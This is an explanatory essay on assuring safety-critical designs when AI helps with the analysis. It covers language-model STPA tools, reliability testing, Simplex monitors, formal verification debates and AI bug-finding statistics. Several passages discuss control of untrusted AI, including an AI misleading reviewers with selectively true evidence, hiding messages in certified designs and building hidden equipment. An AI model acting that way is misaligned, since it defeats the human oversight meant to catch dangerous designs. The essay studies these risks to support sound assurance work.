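Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, is meant to make such oversights less likely. Its premise is that many accidents in complex systems happen while every component is working as its designers intended. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then describe the system as a set of controllers, each with its own control actions, and look for *unsafe control actions* of four types. Finally, they write a constraint to prevent each one. For the action "close the inlet valve", the four types might look like this:

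| Type | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller leaves the valve open although the tank is nearly full |
| Provided when it is unsafe | The controller closes the valve while a cooling system needs the water, and the tank runs dry |
| Wrong time or order | The controller closes the valve two steps late because the reading is old |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller reopens the valve before the level has fallen far enough |

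The second row shows a gap in the specification, which sets only a maximum level. A proof checker would therefore accept a controller that let the tank run dry.

STPA takes a lot of tedious work, so researchers have tried to give some of it to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides the work between a model and a fixed program. The model reads a description of the system and proposes the losses, the hazards, and the controllers with their actions. The program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and failure type. Five controllers with three actions each and four failure types would give 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 slots. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why that failure type does not apply, so it cannot accidentally leave one out. For each unsafe action, the program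 also creates a slot for a safety constraint.

Eight automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording, missing confidence levels and standards not on a reference list. If they find an error, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the block.

The tool is itself relevant to safety, so Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to it. They found hazards such as an unrecorded call to the model, a change of model version between runs, and a system description that someone had altered to steer the analysis. They derived 29 principles for such tools. Of these, 21 concern the content of an analysis, and eight concern the machinery around it, such as logs and version control. They then ran several experiments:

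| Question | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How thorough are different models? | Five models analysed a car's emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing | Between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, on average |
| Can models find the hazards of the tool itself? | A stronger and a weaker pair of models analysed the tool, with all the principles in their instructions | The stronger pair's text matched 18 of the 21 content principles and all eight others; the weaker pair's matched 12 and three |
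| Do the principles change what models write? | 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, under five sets of instructions, three times each, with scores from 0 to 2 | The 21 content principles raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85; general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest gave 1.05 |
| Do fuller instructions reveal more of the tool's hazards? | The weaker pair analysed the tool under the same five sets of instructions, with three repeats | No clear gain: matches with the eight machinery principles averaged 4.7 with no principles and 3.0 with all of them |

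The third result is the clearest. The share of fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. But Tetteh and colleagues wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, so the test partly measures whether models follow instructions.

The second result is harder to interpret because a program counted a principle as found if the text matched certain keywords, and the models already had the principles in their instructions. The models were not simply copying the principles, because 13 analyses of the braking system under the same instructions produced only one reported match with the machinery principles, and it was a false alarm. The stronger pair also found all eight when it analysed a different tool, one that reviews code. Still, the 4.7 matches from models given no principles are better evidence that models can find these hazards unprompted.

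The keyword counts are also rough. When Tetteh and colleagues lengthened the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, the number of machinery principles found rose from three to eight. A language model that judged the same texts agreed only moderately with the keyword program. An early experiment suggested that the full set of principles greatly increased the matches, but Tetteh and colleagues report that a more controlled repeat did not confirm this.

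A filled slot shows only that the tool recorded an answer. The answer may be wrong or trivial, or may dismiss a real danger as not applicable. In one set of runs, eight of a model's answers were cut off, and the tool recorded those slots as not applicable. A more basic problem is that the model chooses the controllers and actions, so if it leaves out the maintenance crew, the program creates no slots for them. Given the same description of the tool, GPT-4o listed 48 unsafe actions and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 248, although the program created a slot for every combination in both cases.

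Newer models would probably be more thorough. But no safety engineers have independently scored the analyses, so nobody knows what share of the real hazards the tool finds. Tetteh and colleagues call the tool "an aid to, not a replacement for" expert review.

### Why testing is not enough

A developer might hope to avoid much of this work by testing the finished system for long enough. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

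e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, this gives about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. The labels in the table come from *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024).

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Level of assurance | Failure-free time for one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | Weak | 125 days | 3 hours |
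| Below 1 in 1 million | Modest | 340 years | 125 days |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | Strong | 340,000 years | 340 years |
| Below 1 in 1 trillion | Exceptional | 340 million years | 340,000 years |

The third row is the usual target for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft. Regulators want such failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the working life of all aircraft of a type, which together may make up to a billion flights.

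Repairing bugs during the test doesn't help enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, uses data on how failure rates fell in six programs as testers removed bugs. If the rates kept falling in the same way until the chance of failure on a ten-hour mission was one in a billion, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

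Aircraft manufacturers can make such strict claims only because engineers examine the design as well as test it. Littlewood and Strigini used commercial aviation as an example of how little testing adds in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. One of them later recalled in a mailing list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the limited operation before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had.

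Bloomfield and Rushby explain how prior confidence in a design makes a feasible amount of testing more useful. With no other information, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n without one. If engineers have examined the design thoroughly and are 95% confident it has no faults, the same n hours make another 10n without a failure likely. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to start, and each year's experience would then support the next. The first passengers bear more risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable because the risk is tolerable from the start.

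Much of this method can't be used for neural networks, because nobody understands how they work well enough to be confident that they contain no faults. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that AI developers lack data on how often serious failures occur, that their systems change over time, and that they have no manageable list of the ways a system can fail. There is also no agreed standard for how much assurance an advanced AI system needs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that developers could accept lower confidence where less harm is possible, but for now they have to decide for themselves how much is enough.

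### Guarding what nobody can verify

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and, instead of relying on them, use separate guards to check them while the system runs. They prefer "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and consider aligning opaque models intractable.

This works best when the guard needs no AI. A drone may fly under AI control while ordinary navigation software checks that it stays inside a permitted area and takes over if it leaves. A self-driving car is harder to guard because recognising other road users usually requires AI. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman pushing a bicycle more than five seconds before hitting and killing her. But its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it never predicted her path.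 A guard using the same classifications could have made the same mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need AI, but want them to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. Current models share errors, which suggests this will be difficult.

The *Simplex architecture* is a well-established way to build a guard. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches to the simpler one when the system nears an unsafe state. Engineers need to verify the monitor, the simpler controller and the switching between controllers, but not the high-performance controller.

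Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied this to neural networks. In their first experiment, a small network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Every two milliseconds, the monitor calculated

v = xᵀPx,

where x contains the angles and speeds of the pendulum and the arm, measured from the balanced position, and P is a fixed matrix. The engineers chose P so that the simple controller should be able to recover from any state with v below 1. When v reached 1, the monitor gave control to the simple controller, and it returned control to the network only when v fell below 0.1. This gap prevented rapid switching back and forth. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched controllers and the pendulum recovered.

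The second experiment used a wheeled rover in a corridor. The monitor used laser distance measurements to limit the rover's speed near obstacles and stop it if it came too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's maximum speed, and the rover still reached the end safely because the monitor slowed it near the walls.

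These tests show that the arrangement works on real hardware, but they would not justify a strict safety claim. The pendulum's network could issue one command bad enough to make recovery impossible before the next check. A monitor that predicted the next state could prevent this, but Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out to save computing time, and never saw the problem occur. On the rover, they kept the side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused too many false stops in the narrow corridor. The rover's trusted side also ran a version of Linux and a large package of robotics software, so its trusted base was far larger than the monitor.

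Simplex also needs a fallback that is ready to use. The independent switch at Buncefield was a simple guard of this kind, but it failed because it lacked a padlock.

### The limits of human review

Guards reduce what people have to judge, but someone still has to approve the guard and the case as a whole. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, make a similar division for AI that advises plant operators. A language model recommends an action, and a separate program checks the evidence, the model's authority, the plant's procedures and the simulated consequences. A recommendation that fails any of these checks is ineligible, however well it does on the others. Even when it passes them all, Misra and colleagues require site-specific engineering review and approval by an accountable person.

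One objection is that people are slow. Claude Sonnet 4's analysis of Tetteh and colleagues' tool contained 248 unsafe actions and 241 constraints. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person more than 80 hours, not counting the time to look for missing controllers. Software maintainers already face a backlog of flaws that AI has found.

People also make poor supervisors of automated systems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, they typically either ignore the automation or trust it completely. Once people have settled on an explanation, they may overlook evidence against it. In 1989, the pilots of a British Midland flight shut down the wrong engine after smoke entered the cabin. Several instruments showed which engine was damaged, but the pilots kept to their first judgement, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth.

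An AI that writes an assurance case could exploit these weaknesses, deliberately or not, with a fluent argument that matches what the reviewers expect. For much the same reason, Tegmark and Omohundro would accept only formal proofs from an untrusted AI. Aviation's record is only somewhat reassuring, because its reviewers learned their work on arguments written by people.

Safety engineers reply that reviewers don't need to examine every system equally closely, and that programs can check proofs, update evidence and find missing links in an argument. They add that the structure of the case makes a weak step easier to spot, even when it is well written. Reviewers can ask for the original measurements and have a different team or a different AI write the counter-case. A regulator could also test its reviewers with planted flaws, as it would test an AI certifier.

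These replies are fairly convincing about speed, provided that nobody can approve a system just because the review is late. They are less convincing about persuasion, because a misleading case may contain only true evidence and valid reasoning. It could prove that the tank's controller works with readings two time steps old, include a month of good measurements and omit the fact that the gauge sticks. A reviewer would have to ask for the maintenance log to catch the omission.

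## Fourth view: separation does not make advanced AI designs safe to accept

An AI that can mislead reviewers with true evidence and valid reasoning may be able to get a dangerous design past any certifier. Sceptics therefore doubt that separating analysis from certification helps with the most powerful designs. They also doubt that a proof about a machine can rule out harm in the world around it, even when nobody is trying to mislead.

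### Designs from an untrusted designer

Sceptics object to the common suggestion of keeping a powerful AI in isolation and using only its designs. They argue that the AI can still affect the world through those designs, because people will build them. People could trust a design without trusting the AI that produced it if they had a fast, foolproof way to confirm that the design is safe. The method would have to be fast because a developer that spends years checking each design may fall behind a less careful one. The sceptics say that nobody has such a method for designs powerful enough to matter.

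One reply is that the certifier should accept only designs that people can fully understand, or that belong to a familiar type with an established method of checking. It would reject everything else, including many safe designs, which would make the system less useful but not less safe. Sceptics respond that they know of no design that could protect the world from careless AI developers and is simple enough for a person to check, at least while a superintelligent designer is trying to mislead that person.

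This response is convincing if everything depends on one decisive design, but much weaker if people can benefit from thousands of modest ones, such as valve controllers and repaired software. It also assumes that a person has to understand the design. With a proof checker, nobody has to, provided somebody has stated precisely what "safe" means. To reject proof checkers, the sceptics need to show that people cannot write such a statement, or that a proof of it would not hold in the real world.

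### Proofs and physical machines

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees of this kind cannot be achieved in the near term for the threats that matter most. He is responding to the plans of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. He points out that proofs apply to symbols that follow complete rules, and scientists have nothing like complete rules for physics, chemistry or biology.

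One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

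Dickson also notes that manufacturers do not supply proofs that a drone cannot hurt anyone or that a self-driving car will not crash. Such proofs would be very valuable, so he thinks engineers would already have produced some if they were practical. This was reasonable evidence in 2024, but it is weaker now because AI has reduced the labour of writing proofs, which was part of the obstacle.

Omohundro and Ammann reply that a proof does not need an exact model. It needs a *sound overapproximation*, meaning a model that allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. The tank's model is one, since it allows any inflow up to 5 litres per step. Omohundro's example is an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, which obeys

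mx″ = −kx.

Here m is the mass, k is the stiffness of the spring, x is the distance from the resting position and x″ is the acceleration. If v is the speed, the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes. The second term cannot exceed the total, so at all times

|x| ≤ √(2E/k).

With at most 1 joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting position. Showing this doesn't require simulating its path or knowing exactly where it started.

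This is a good answer to the claim that a guarantee requires an exact simulation, but it does not show that the model's assumptions are true. Friction only removes energy from a real spring, so the bound still holds, but a child who pushes the weight adds energy, which can break the bound. People also have to find a quantity like energy, and nobody knows of one that would keep a human brain or a large neural network within safe limits.

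A bound can also be sound but too loose to be useful. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. A simple method that treats each x separately will put x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. More careful methods track how quantities are related, but the work of tracking every relationship grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification. Omohundro and Ammann largely accept this, and would certify the designs that such a model produces, not the model itself.

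Ammann's own example of a useful simplification comes from a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind built and trained in simulation. Three extra springs in the simulation stood in for the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The robot could beat most people. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody had proved how large the simulation's errors could be, so a safe version would need a monitor and a backup, as in the Simplex architecture.

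Dickson accepts that engineers may get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Ammann thinks this could be enough. In one variant of Simplex, the certifier only has to look a couple of steps ahead and establish that the backup could still bring the system to safety. This works for the tank, where the backup can shut the valve, but not for the release of a virus, which no backup can reverse.

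### Harm to people

Dickson's second argument is that the most serious AI threats involve people, who are much harder to model than machines. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, he says, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

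The data are missing too. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and a proof would show that the synthesiser cannot make anything else. He says he and Tegmark never proposed using simulation to work out which DNA is safe. Using a list replaces a biology problem with string comparison, which a program can do easily. The manufacturer would still have to protect the machine against physical tampering. The certificate's value would also depend on the quality of the board's list, and researchers would have to wait for the board to approve every new sequence.

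Dickson's argument applies better to a more ambitious proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which would put a limit on the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence. Ammann defends a version of this for viruses. A program would check whether any protein that the virus can make could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, the virus could not infect people. For each pair of proteins, the program would need to model only a tiny patch of cell surface instead of a whole body.

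This is a real reply to the demand for a full simulation, but Ammann says it is beyond current abilities. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. And it would miss other dangers, including one Dickson mentions, in which someone uses a gene-editing tool to insert harmful DNA directly into human cells.

The sceptics have won the argument about misinformation so far. A chatbot's developer cannot know whether a user will repeat an answer in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Ammann agrees that proof is a poor way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally.

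Similar trouble can arise even when the model includes no people. Suppose the specification forbids a program from damaging any other computer on the internet. A sequence of ordinary requests might trigger a bug in someone else's server, even one that nobody has discovered. A proof that rules this out would need to cover every server the program might contact. Proving that a program resists attacks is much easier than proving that it cannot damage anything else.

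### Whether the proof describes this machine

Even a proof with a good specification and world model may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson points out that a buyer cannot easily confirm that every wire and transistor matches the proof, or that the manufacturer has not added a backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot see the machine at all. He concludes that such proofs would require intensive, continuous inspections, which AI companies may refuse to allow.

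Ammann suggests using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular system. These can show that the software has not changed since the certifier examined it, but not that a sensor works or that a factory made the chip correctly. In a thesis for ARIA, Ammann also says that how outsiders could know a proof belongs to the system in front of them is an open problem. Dickson is probably right that inspections would have to continue. But inspectors already visit aircraft and chemical plants, so certificates would cost more but still be useful.

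### Whether AI can supply the missing models

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but doubts that it will help enough with world models and specifications until it is far more capable than people, by which point its help would come too late. He argues that experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, so adding AI workers that only match human experts may not change much.

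AI has quickly become better at proofs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI's success rate at one kind of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. On a harder task, in which AI writes both the code and a proof, the success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. But Dickson expected AI to do this part of the work well. Similarly, people gave LLM2Cert's language model the equations of motion and the unsafe region.

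Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write models much as they already help programmers write code. The assistants could suggest missing parts, extract hypotheses from scientific papers and look for cases that would surprise the experts. This approach seems likely to work for power grids and supply chains, where the science is fairly mature. Dickson's comparison with human experts also seems too pessimistic, because developers can run many copies of an AI at once, around the clock. But more labour does not guarantee a usable model of how people respond to persuasion, and nobody has produced one.

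### Who writes the specification

The circularity objection applies even if AI becomes excellent at modelling. Suppose one AI turns "nobody can fly this plane into a building" into a formal specification. A second AI writes the flight software and a proof, and a proof checker accepts the proof. Nobody has to trust the second AI, but the first may have left a gap in the specification. If people cannot understand the specification, they still have to trust the AI that wrote it.

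Everyday concepts can cause this problem even if the AI is honest. A colour picture with 1,024 pixels on each side consists of about 3.1 million numbers. A formal specification of "this picture contains a dog" would be a mathematical function of those numbers, and nobody knows how to write a good one by hand. The best substitute is a neural network trained on pictures of dogs. A proof that another network always gives the same answers would not show that either network identifies dogs correctly.

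Tegmark and Omohundro respond that people should stay in charge of the specification. Omohundro adds that simple rules can prevent a lot of harm. Nearly all software should stay within its own memory and keep private data private, so people could write these rules once and reuse them. For dangerous equipment, they could start with existing rules, such as those for laboratories that handle hazardous organisms.

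Ammann likewise wants specifications that mark certain states as forbidden, instead of trying to express everything people value. AI assistants could search for gaps, but people would still write and check the final text. Dalrymple would let only assistants no smarter than people help with the drafting.

These replies break the circle when people can read and understand the whole specification, as they can for the tank, whose specification is one sentence. With a specification of thousands of pages, people would depend on an AI assistant to tell them which parts to examine, and it could mislead them by choosing which problems to show. Ammann's programme is funding research on this kind of auditing, which suggests that the problem remains unsolved.

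A short specification has the opposite weakness of leaving many details open. Dalrymple has acknowledged that a malicious AI could hide unwanted content in details of a certified design that the specification ignores. In response, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the design is the only acceptable one. If any whole-number threshold from 1 to 85 is acceptable for the tank, the AI's choice can carry log₂ 85, or about 6.4 bits of information. If the specification requires the highest safe threshold, the AI can only answer 85 or decline, which carries at most one bit.

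Most programs are harder to restrict in this way, because programmers can write the same program in many forms. For these programs, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice of form can carry. That limits hidden messages, but does not help if the required design is itself harmful in a way the specification does not cover.

### Narrow machines and general AI

Much of this disagreement mixes two separate questions. The first is whether useful certificates are possible for narrow engineered systems, such as a controller or a piece of software. The second is whether certificates could make a general-purpose AI safe.

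The two sides are fairly close on narrow systems. Dickson expects formal verification to make cars and drones safer and to help protect the software of power plants and water treatment works. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches. Ammann limits her claims to fields with solid science, where small disturbances do not lead to wildly unpredictable results. The two sides still disagree about how far such guarantees can extend into the physical world and whether "guarantee" is the right word.

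The larger dispute is about general AI. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". Ammann claims less, and wants to contain AI that could help criminals cause large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new laws of physics. People would use this AI to produce many certified systems, each for a narrow purpose. Together these might cover a large part of the economy, even if nobody certified the AI itself.

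Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this would be enough. He argues that explicit software will not match machine learning at everything, so companies will keep using uncertified AI where it works better. People can also turn an AI that only answers questions into one that acts, using a simple loop that keeps asking it for the best next action and carries out the answer. In response, Omohundro points to the proof-checking hardware that he and Tegmark proposed for dangerous machines. But a hostile AI might build its own equipment somewhere hidden, which Omohundro agrees could be a huge problem. His long-term solution requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, which would need far more cooperation than certifying one factory.

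Advocates sometimes use the danger of general AI to show that certificates matter, and the success of narrow systems to show that certificates are feasible. Hatfield-Dodds has complained about this, and the complaint seems fair. A reader made a similar point about *Provably Safe AI*, an essay by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro that shares its title with Tegmark's talk. The essay discusses superhuman AI arriving in 2028 or 2029, but one project proposed in the discussion that followed was to prove that prediction markets and voting systems work as designed. The reader pointed out that this is more feasible but would do nothing about bioweapons made with AI.

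### What would count as evidence

Hatfield-Dodds has made a bet based on his doubts about narrow systems. In 2024, he staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework that nobody would soon produce a mechanical lock with a valid proof that it cannot be picked. He wins if there is no such design by the end of 2026, or if nobody has made at least three working copies. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, with the full design available to them in advance. He loses if they make a serious attempt and fail. At these odds, the bet makes financial sense for him only if he thinks his chance of losing is below about 9%.

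The lock is a good test because it is small and physical, and because somebody has to define "pick" well enough to cover tricks nobody has thought of. Dickson treats the absence of such examples in everyday use as evidence that they are impractical, so by his reasoning a few of them in use would count against his view.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes a possible software test of the supporters' position. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of systems such as power grids and air traffic control. If attackers repeatedly got through by exploiting something the proof didn't cover, that would support the sceptics' view that the assumptions are the weak point. If the firewall kept attackers out for years, that would be good evidence for certificates in narrow systems, but weak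 evidence about general AI.

Neither side has proposed an equally clear test for general AI. Omohundro declined to bet on the projects in his essay, saying he was arguing that people should attempt them, not predicting that they would. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that their approach is the only path would be false if someone found another method with equally strong guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds has suggested an exercise closer to the hard cases, which is to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of biologists such as Kevin Esvelt. A convincing solution would be much stronger evidence against the sceptics than an unpickable lock, because it would have to deal with living things, human intentions and experiments that nobody has yet thought of.

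## How well AI finds design flaws, and what a clean report shows

An AI analyst will probably do much of the searching for flaws before a design is certified, whoever certifies it. Leading models now find many real flaws, at least in software. It is much harder to tell how many they miss, and a certifier needs to know that before giving any weight to a clean report (one that lists no flaws).

### From candidate to patch

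Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from general release, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 the model had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%, as real. The projects' maintainers had fixed 97.

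A candidate is only a crash or a suspicion that the model has recorded. Usually, one of six outside firms tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainers, who decide what to do. Anthropic sends some candidates straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

Anthropic (2026) gives newer totals on its public dashboard, and these include findings by other Claude models. Both columns of the table count flaws of every severity.

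| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms reviewed nearly 4,500 candidates between the two dates, but the number waiting for review grew from about 21,000 to about 32,000. By November, maintainers had patched only an eighth of the flaws reported to them. They were also doing much of the triage themselves, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to them without an outside check.

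In May, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its candidate flaws as serious, meaning high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

The model was better at recognising flaws than at judging how serious they were. Help Net Security, using figures from the software security company Echo, looked at 27 flaws that had received public identifiers. The model had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessments. The maintainers rated one flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. The model had only the source code, which doesn't show who holds such credentials in practice.

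VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also questions the 94% figure. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Anthropic's newer scanning service sends out findings that nobody has reviewed. Of 34 published reports from that service, curl's maintainers judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and accepted six as low in severity. They had not yet assessed the other nine.

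This does not refute the 94%, because the firms and the maintainers used different criteria. The firms count a flaw as real even if somebody has already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it poses no threat in normal use. The curl figures come from a single project, but they suggest that a "real" flaw may not matter to the people who run the software.

VulnCheck also noted that Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses that label only for a finding that turns out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck seems to have misread the number as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first.

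### Precision and coverage

Even if every reported flaw were real and serious, the analyst might have missed most of the flaws in the design. Two ratios keep these questions apart:

precision = real flaws reported / all flaws reported

coverage = real flaws reported / all real flaws in the design

Reviewers can measure a model's precision by triaging its reports to see what share describe real flaws. They can't measure its coverage, the share of the program's flaws that it found, because nobody has a list of the flaws it missed. Suppose a model reports 100 flaws in a program and 94 are real. Its precision is 94% whether the program contains 100 flaws or 1,000, but its coverage is 94% in the first case and 9.4% in the second.

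A developer can increase precision but reduce coverage by instructing the AI analyst to report only high-confidence findings. Overworked maintainers may well want this. A certifier would usually rather review more false alarms than risk certifying a design with a missed flaw.

The precision figures may not apply to the unreviewed candidates either. Echo points out that the firms probably did not review a random sample, and Anthropic's numbers support this. In May, candidates the model had rated high or critical made up about 90% of those reviewed but only 27% of the total.

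Mozilla's work on Firefox provides some indirect evidence about what share of flaws AI finds. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. If nearly all of the 271 were already present in version 148, the earlier search had found at most about 9% of the flaws now known. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the model may not account for the whole difference. Nobody knows what share of Firefox's flaws Mythos Preview found.

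Benchmarks can measure coverage directly, because the testers know which flaws are there. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But CyberGym is made up of known flaws, and flaws that no one has found yet are probably harder to find on average.

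### Searching designs before anyone uses them

Most of this evidence comes from software already in use. Finding flaws earlier is more valuable, and there are a few examples of AI doing so.

Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the Miden virtual machine before its launch. Miden lets someone prove that a program ran correctly without revealing its private data. Its core library is written in a special assembly language. The reviewers had never seen this language, and there were almost no tools to help people read it.

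The reviewers had six months to prepare, and AI agents used that time to build the missing tools. These included support for a code editor, a decompiler that translates the assembly language into something more readable, and an analyser that looks for faults without running the code. The agents also modelled in Lean how the machine executes instructions. The decompiler took the most work. One AI system wrote it and another reviewed the code. After each new feature, agents decompiled a random set of procedures and compared the results with the originals.

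The tools exposed real security flaws. In one, the code accepted a value from the prover, the party that has to show the program ran correctly, without validating it. A dishonest prover could have used this to forge digital signatures and steal money from account holders. The work in Lean also produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness, covering a large component of the core library. If the Lean model matches the real machine, the properties proved hold regardless of how hard the analyst looked for flaws. For everything else, the number of flaws found doesn't show how much the search covered, as with Anthropic's scans.

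Finding flaws early matters even more for chips, because a finished chip is hard to patch. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes contests in which the organisers plant security flaws in the design of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and teams try to find them. Paria and colleagues used simulation, formal verification, automatic checks for suspicious code, random testing and a language model, GPT-4o.

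Paria and colleagues gave an AI model one part of the design at a time, along with the secrets that part had to protect and the kinds of weakness common in such parts. For each flaw it suspected, the model wrote a formal property that a correct design would satisfy. The researchers required suspected flaws to be tested by simulation or formal verification, partly because a model can write a property that looks right but means the wrong thing.

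They list three flaws from this work:

- Software could read a secret key from the chip. Formal verification also found this flaw.
- An error could cause the chip to wipe its secret registers at the wrong time. Formal verification and the automatic code checks both found this too, and a simulation reproduced it using a test that a language model had written.
- A fixed setting disabled a defence against attackers who infer secrets from side effects of the chip's operation. This one does not appear among the examples that Paria and colleagues give for the other methods.

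The organisers knew which flaws they had planted, so the contests could have measured coverage well. But Paria and colleagues do not report what share of the flaws each method found. GPT-4o is also well out of date, so a newer model would probably do better.

An analyst can start even earlier, with a written design that has no code yet. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes several trials on designs for the Monad blockchain, a shared ledger of payments. Monad accepts transactions before it has worked out the effects of the most recent ones, so it must ensure that each sender can still pay the fee. To do this, the designers reserved 10 coins in each account for fees. But their first document protected only the sender's reserve, even though a transaction could sometimes drain someone else's account.

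Engineers found this flaw in 2025 while proving the design correct by hand. In June 2026, Category Labs gave the old document to Claude Opus 4.8 at a high effort setting, and the model missed the flaw. It did find a different flaw in the same document, and Category Labs thinks that one may be harder to spot. A report can therefore identify a real, subtle flaw and still miss one that may be easier to find.

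### When the search finds nothing

In ARIA's original thesis for Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple argued that evaluations of AI models can reveal danger but offer little reassurance when they find none. An evaluation covers a limited set of questions, while users may ask other questions or build the model into larger systems that nobody tested. Skilled people who try to provoke bad behaviour can be more inventive, but they can't try everything either. By the same reasoning, an analyst that searches a design can reveal flaws, but a clean report offers little reassurance that there are none.

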